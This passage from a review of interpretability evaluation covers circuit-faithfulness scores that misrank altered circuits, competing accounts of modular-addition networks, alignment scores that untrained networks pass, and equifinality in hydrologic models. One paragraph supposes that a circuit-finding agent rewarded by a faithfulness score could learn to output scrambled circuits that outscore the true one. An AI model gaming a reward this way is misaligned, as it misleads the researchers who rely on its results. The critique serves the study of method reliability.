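Each altered circuit in the first experiment was the known or published circuit with some connections removed and the same number added from outside it. For the acronym task, whole attention heads were swapped instead. Under resampling, some pairs of altered circuits were misranked in all 14 tasks, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%. On the year task, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% when zeros were used.

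They then ran four automated methods 30 times on each task, which gave 1,680 circuits. On the four language-model tasks, the results under resampling were:

| Method | How it chooses connections | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | The same, using integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 |
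| ACDC | Tests connections in turn and drops those with little effect | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | Learns by training which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 |

These rates overstate the problem. In most tasks, Q is based on 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each), and the median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and any score will misrank about half of all pairs that differ only by chance. The loss was at least 5 points in 36 of the 959 misranked pairs, and those 36 were less than 1% of all pairs compared. With zeros, the problem was clearly serious, because between 38% and 44% of pairs were misranked and the loss was at least 5 points in nearly a quarter of those.

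### A scrambled circuit that beat the known one

The most striking failure involved an InterpBench network that swaps neighbouring items in a list. The known circuit agreed with the intact network on 99.89% of answers. Geng and colleagues compared it with 180 altered versions, and used zeros for the faithfulness score:

| Connections swapped | Average agreement with the intact network | Worse circuits that outscored the known one |
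|---|---|---|
| One | 93% | 10 of 30 |
| 5% | 86% | 17 of 30 |
| 10% | 65% | 18 of 30 |
| 20% | 46% | 25 of 30 |
| 50% | 15% | 29 of 30 |
| 75% | 11% | 30 of 30 |

A total of 129 altered circuits scored higher than the known circuit, although their agreement was 61 points lower on average. They included every circuit that kept only a quarter of the true connections.

Part of the explanation is probably that KL penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the intact model is certain of its answers. A useless circuit that spreads its probability evenly over 11 answers then scores −2.4. A circuit that is certain and right on nine prompts out of ten, but gives the right answer a probability of e⁻³⁰ on the tenth, scores −3, so KL ranks it lower. A simpler score, the probability of the right answer minus that of the others, would rank these two correctly, and it misranked only 15 of the 180 comparisons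 on the list-swapping network. But it isn't a safe replacement, because on the indirect-object task, again with zeros, it misranked 143 of 180, while KL misranked 7.

Using zeros also matters. On the list-swapping network, KL misranked only 2 of the 180 comparisons with resampling and none with averages. Gupta and colleagues had already found that zeros make components outside their planted circuits look important. The case is therefore strong evidence against combining zeros with KL, but provides little evidence about faithfulness scores in general.

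### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from outside the circuit. Changing those signals gives the components unfamiliar inputs, and one circuit may then perform better than another for reasons unrelated to how well it explains the model.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the automated methods. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on new prompts. This corrected 96 of the 100 errors, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

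The result shows that rankings depend on the outside signals, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the errors. Some reversals would happen by chance with so many attempts. If each set had an independent 5% chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 attempts would reverse it 92% of the time. Success on new prompts rules out flukes of particular prompts, but not this effect of making many attempts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no matched random controls, and that restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. Repeating the search on correctly ranked pairs would help. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as often, the reversals would show only that the rankings are fragile.

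### What the yardstick measures

Q is also a faithfulness measure of a kind, since it too runs the circuit with replaced signals. Under resampling, it differs from F only in the prompts and in using just the chosen answer rather than all the probabilities. Suppose the intact model gives 51% to answer A and 49% to B. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 99% and 1%. The first has an F of −0.0008 and the second −1.57, but only the second chooses A, so it scores better on Q. Most people would say that the first is closer to the model. Some of the misrankings may therefore be errors in Q.

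A high Q also doesn't identify the mechanism, as Geng and colleagues state and their results on planted algorithms show. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the known circuit, by up to 2.5 points, and on the tenth they tied. Choosing circuits by Q would have meant rejecting the right answer on those nine. Geng and colleagues' main finding is therefore that two measures of behaviour can disagree, sometimes badly. The list-swapping case goes further because it doesn't depend on Q, and the known circuit there is right by construction.

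Gupta and colleagues score circuits more directly, by how many of the true connections a method finds and how many false ones it adds. This is the better test of whether a method has found the mechanism, but it only works on networks built to contain a known algorithm.

### From planted algorithms to ordinary models

Success on planted algorithms shows that a method can find a mechanism when a compact one exists. In 11 of the 16 main InterpBench networks, replacing any component of the circuit changed every answer. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, replacing a component changed 2.8% of answers on average, so GPT-2 probably spreads the work across more components or has backups. Ordinary models also use the same components for many tasks, and several circuits may explain one behaviour equally well.

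A method's failure on these networks is more informative than its success, though not conclusive. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails there won't work on large models either. Thurnherr and Scheurer reason similarly about compiled networks. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on features that only real models have, and InterpBench seems to provide an example. Its networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they made no errors. EAP depends on gradients, which may be why it did poorly there, and it could do better on ordinary models.

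Errors in the scores matter more when a search relies on them. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to find circuits by removing connections, with a faithfulness score as the reward. If scrambled circuits can outscore the true one, such an agent could learn to produce them. Using several scores at once gives only partial protection. In 8.5% of comparisons between circuits from the automated methods on the language-model tasks, all three scores that Geng and colleagues tried ranked the worse circuit higher.

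The same kind of training could probably build a simple bucket model into a river LSTM. Hydrologists could then check whether their probes detect a soil-water store known to be there, and whether they also detect one in a network trained without the bucket model.

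## When several mechanisms fit, or none is known

If a network has no planted algorithm to check explanations against, researchers can disagree about how it works, even if it only adds two numbers.

### Clock and pizza

In addition modulo 12, 5 + 9 = 2, just as nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that such networks might learn. Both algorithms begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°.

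The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 2 sits at 60°. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0, −1) for 9, so it has to multiply them:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.87)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, so the answer is 2.

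The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint (−0.43, −0.25) of the two points, which lies inside the circle at 210°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, running from 30° to 210°. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This requires something like an absolute value, which ordinary layers compute easily, but no multiplication of the inputs.

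The pizza algorithm has a weak spot. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line at once. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c reflect this:

clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| · cos( w(a + b − c) )

Here a and b are the numbers and w is the angle between neighbours, 30° in this case. When c is correct, the last factor is 1, so the clock score is always 1, while the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are.

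| Sum | Clock score for the answer 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

To look for this signature, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A result of 0 would mean the difference fully determines the score. A network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. When they limited the first network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With that one circle, the network got only 33% of sums right. With three circles, each with the numbers in a different order, it got 91% right, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

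Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can lead a network to learn a different algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disagree in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025). They downloaded the same two networks and examined each group of neurons that works with one circle. In both networks, the signals entering these neurons formed the same filled disc, the pattern that midpoints make, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close together. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

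*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single algorithm in both networks, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. Each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer down to numbers a certain distance apart, and the groups together narrow it to one.

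The shared disc is good evidence that the two networks do much the same thing in that layer. But the difference between 0.17 and 0.85 remains, so their outputs still depend on a − b to very different degrees. Whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count the explanations that fit a single network, which is feasible only for very small networks. Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

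They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they tried every possible circuit, kept those that gave the right answers on their own, and listed the logic gates each neuron in them could represent. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they swapped values between runs to find neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. This produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

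Suppose a neuron computes A + 2B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If every value above 0 counts as "on", the neuron looks like the gate "A or B". If only values above 1 count, it looks like a copy of B, and if only 3 counts, it looks like "A and B". All three readings are accurate, and the neuron carries enough information for any of them.

Some of the roughly 45,000 interpretations therefore contradict each other less than one might expect from the total. The circuit test was also lenient, because a circuit that works alone need not be the one the intact network relies on. And XOR has only four input combinations, so many different explanations can fit them. Training a network on up to four gates at once did reduce the number of interpretations.

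The problem remains despite these objections. The search that started from algorithms used interventions and still found many interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

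### A score that untrained networks can pass

The usual measure for the swapping test is interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose a candidate algorithm computes an intermediate value and then uses it to get the answer. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then:

1. translates the network's hidden state into a new list of numbers, using a reversible function φ, and assigns some of these numbers to the intermediate value;
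2. replaces those numbers in the base run with the ones from the source run;
3. translates the list back and lets the network finish;
4. makes the same replacement in the algorithm.

The score is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm then give the same answer. Researchers fit φ to maximize this share, usually restricting it to linear functions such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried more flexible functions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In one task, a network received four items and had to judge whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. With the most flexible φ, an untrained network with random weights scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Untrained language models scored 100% on the indirect-object task, although they couldn't complete the sentences.

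The paper also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some φ aligns the two. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every layer can lead to every possible answer. Then φ can act as a lookup table, identifying the inputs from the hidden states and setting up the swap so that the network gives the algorithm's answer. A perfect score can therefore come entirely from φ, just as a flexible probe can compute the answer itself.

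Sutter and colleagues discuss several remedies, each with a cost:

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Allow only linear functions | Misses information stored in other ways |
| Report how the score rises with the complexity of φ | Nobody has a principled rule for trading one against the other |
| Test φ on a different kind of input | Requires inputs that really differ from those used to fit it |

Linear functions can miss information that a network holds, as they did in the Othello network, where linear probes couldn't read a disc's colour. Still, linear functions gave the most sensible results here. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the linear score rose over training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible φ scored near 100% throughout. The third remedy also exposed the problem, because a φ fitted to sentences with one set of names did badly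 on sentences with other names. An ordinary test set with familiar names would not have revealed this. It would also help to publish the score of an untrained network alongside every result, as careful probing studies already do.

### Equifinality

Hydrologists have long faced the same problem, which they call equifinality. Suppose a catchment gets 1,000 mm of rain a year and 400 mm leaves by the river. In one model, the other 600 mm evaporates. In another, 450 mm evaporates and 150 mm drains to deep groundwater. Both can fit the river's flow equally well. If a warmer climate raises evaporation by 10%, the first model predicts 340 mm of flow and the second 355 mm.

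To reduce this ambiguity, hybrid river models fix the structure and leave only the parameters to a neural network, but this works only if the structure limits what the model can do. *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* (Poudel and Steinschneider, 2026) reports that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2024) let an LSTM adjust the parameters of three structures over time. One had several realistic water stores, one had a single bucket, and one combined processes in a way that made no physical sense. All three performed about as well as an LSTM alone.

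A simple calculation suggests why. If a bucket holds S mm and releases a fraction k of it each day, the flow is kS. A network that can change k every day can produce almost any flow from almost any bucket. To get 3 mm, it sets k to 0.03 if the bucket holds 100 mm, or to 0.015 if it holds 200 mm. The network therefore mostly determines the flow, even though the bucket has a physical name.

Poudel and Steinschneider tested whether the inputs to such networks need to mean anything. Their hybrids use HBV, a conventional river model with 20 parameters, on 531 US catchments. In one version, a simple feed-forward network chooses fixed parameters for each catchment from 30 descriptors, such as climate, elevation and soil type. They also trained it on shuffled descriptors, giving each catchment the complete set from another one, and on latitude and longitude alone. These are the median efficiencies:

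| Descriptors | Known catchments, other years | New catchments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Shuffled | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Latitude and longitude only | 0.64 | 0.62 |

With shuffled descriptors, the network may receive a rainforest's description for a desert catchment, but it always receives the same false description for that catchment. It can therefore use the description to identify the catchment and learn suitable parameters for it. This fails in new catchments, where the descriptions are unfamiliar. Latitude and longitude work well there, probably because neighbouring catchments tend to be similar. A hybrid that used an LSTM to choose the parameters showed the same pattern.

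So a good score in known catchments is not evidence that a model has learned how soil or rock affects a river. But the experiment doesn't show that the model with correct descriptors makes no use of their physical meaning, because the other two rows come from separately trained models. A direct test would be to change only the soil type given to the original model and check whether its parameters respond sensibly.

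In the hybrid with an LSTM, some parameters varied seasonally in certain catchments, but letting them vary during testing gave no better predictions than keeping them fixed. Poudel and Steinschneider suggest that the variation may reflect only equifinality, with the network moving between parameter sets that work equally well, rather than a real seasonal process.

### Is it right to correct a bad rain gauge?

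In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that forcing a network to conserve water might make its predictions worse, because the network would be less able to correct for errors in the recorded rain and flow. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this on 530 US catchments with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. The two disagree about long-term totals, with Daymet generally higher in the eastern half of the country. These are the median efficiencies:

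| Model | Daymet | NLDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sacramento model | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation generally harms prediction, but the harm is tiny. The difference of 0.01 with Daymet is within the margin of error. By Kling–Gupta efficiency, the ordinary LSTM was better than the mass-conserving one in 323 catchments and worse in 208 with Daymet, but better in 249 and worse in 282 with NLDAS. The clearest support for their conclusion is that the ordinary LSTM's predictions contained slightly more information about the observed flow with both datasets. Whether or not conservation harms prediction, it explains very little of the gap between the networks and the Sacramento model, which was the paper's other main conclusion.

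Both networks learned to correct the rainfall. With Daymet, the Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the east, which suggests that Daymet overstates the rain there. Neither network had this problem, and both predicted better with Daymet than with NLDAS. The mass-conserving network can't add water when the record shows too little rain, but it can remove surplus rain through its outlet for losses, which probably explains why conserving mass reduced its accuracy so little.

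Such a correction can count as a right or wrong reason, depending on the reference mechanism. Suppose a gauge reads 20% too high and half of the real rain reaches the river. When 100 mm falls, the gauge records 120 mm and the river carries 50 mm, so a network trained on this record learns to convert 5/12 of recorded rain into flow. That fraction is correct for the process that produced the data, which includes the gauge, but wrong for the catchment alone. If someone repairs the gauge, the network will predict 42 mm of flow from the same 100 mm of rain, when the river carries 50 mm.

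For next-day forecasts from the same gauge, a model can rely on the correction and still be right for a good reason. Someone who wants to learn about the catchment needs a model with a separate correction for the gauge, followed by a river model that conserves water. Flow data alone can't show how much of the 5/12 belongs to each part, but a second, more accurate gauge could. Frame and colleagues also point out that global climate models must conserve water, whatever the effect on local accuracy.

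### Working without a trusted reference

When no reference is reliable enough, researchers can at least check whether several training runs agree. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because runs that agree may all share a bias. The single cell in the Colorado HydroLSTM showed no consistent pattern over 20 runs, so no one run is a sound basis for a theory of the catchment. With the two identical rain gauges, however, the runs could agree and still all rely partly on the gauge in the wrong valley.

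Comparing runs is harder when nobody can describe the mechanism in any of them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a score called congruity. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering only the components that don't affect the task. They then check whether a variant's hidden states are closer to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the other network. Two hidden states count as close if a linear formula can convert one into the other. If the networks share a mechanism, the variant of the same network should be closer about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If it is always closer, congruity is 0.

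Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on a task with known answers, in which networks check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that count. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families, in line with earlier studies of their circuits. The method still requires knowing which components don't matter, so the weaknesses of circuit-finding also apply to it. It also can't show that a shared mechanism is the right one.

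A more powerful approach is to choose experiments on which rival mechanisms disagree. If f and g are the predictions of two rivals and σ is the measurement error, the best experiment x is the one that maximises

|f(x) − g(x)| / σ

The two water budgets above match today and differ by 15 mm after evaporation rises, so distinguishing them requires measurements of annual flow accurate to a few per cent. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law would be much easier to distinguish if a planet were given sudden pushes. Experimenters can choose conditions under which two models' predictions differ even when both models are trained networks and the truth is unknown, as Zang and colleagues did with voltage protocols.

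The conclusion should also name the rival mechanisms that were compared. Zhong and colleagues had strong evidence that the pizza formula fitted one of their networks better than the clock formula did. That comparison couldn't rule out a third description, and later researchers proposed one. The claim "pizza rather than clock" is therefore easier to defend than "the network uses the pizza algorithm".

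### When the right behaviour is enough

In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured how often a model that passes demanding tests has the right structure. Their benchmark gives each AI agent a simulated system with hidden equations. The agent spends a limited budget on experiments, then submits a program to predict the measurements. Nine language models each investigated the same 80 systems.

Hidden tests then evaluated the programs on unfamiliar starting points or inputs, new interventions, and much longer runs. For most systems, a program passed only if its error stayed below a tenth of the system's variation in every group of tests. Fitting the original experiments did not reliably predict success. Of 321 working programs that failed on systems without randomness, 163 had fitted the agent's own data closely. They failed mostly in the unfamiliar starting conditions and the longer runs.

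In total, 230 programs passed. Ji and colleagues compared them with the true ones, ignoring the values of the coefficients and the names of the variables:

| Compared with the true program | Passing programs |
|---|---|
| Same terms | 6 |
| Different terms, but the same variables affect each other | 171 |
| Extra or missing links between variables | 28 |
| Different number of hidden variables | 25 |

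So 224 of the 230 had at least one different term. Many of these differences are probably harmless, such as one levelling-off curve in place of another. Programs that passed the tests were more likely to have the right structure, with 77% having the correct links between variables, compared with 54% of all submitted programs. Passing is therefore useful evidence, but nearly a quarter of the programs that passed still had the wrong links or the wrong number of hidden variables.

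Two models can also be equivalent in the stronger sense that they always make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms. No experiment could distinguish them, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient. The programs in the benchmark are equivalent only to within a 10% error, on the measured quantities and in the conditions tested. That is enough to predict those quantities in similar conditions, just as a weather model without the butterfly effect can be good enough for next week's forecast.

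Accurate prediction isn't enough to answer questions about the hidden parts. One simulated system contained two populations, each living on its own hidden resource and using up the other's. GPT 6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, submitted a program that passed with an error of 9.1%, but in the program both populations use up both resources. If the first population died out, the program would predict that both resources recover, when in the true system only the second population's resource would. An ecologist who had measured only the populations would have little reason to doubt this prediction. Measuring the resources after removing one population would show that it is wrong.
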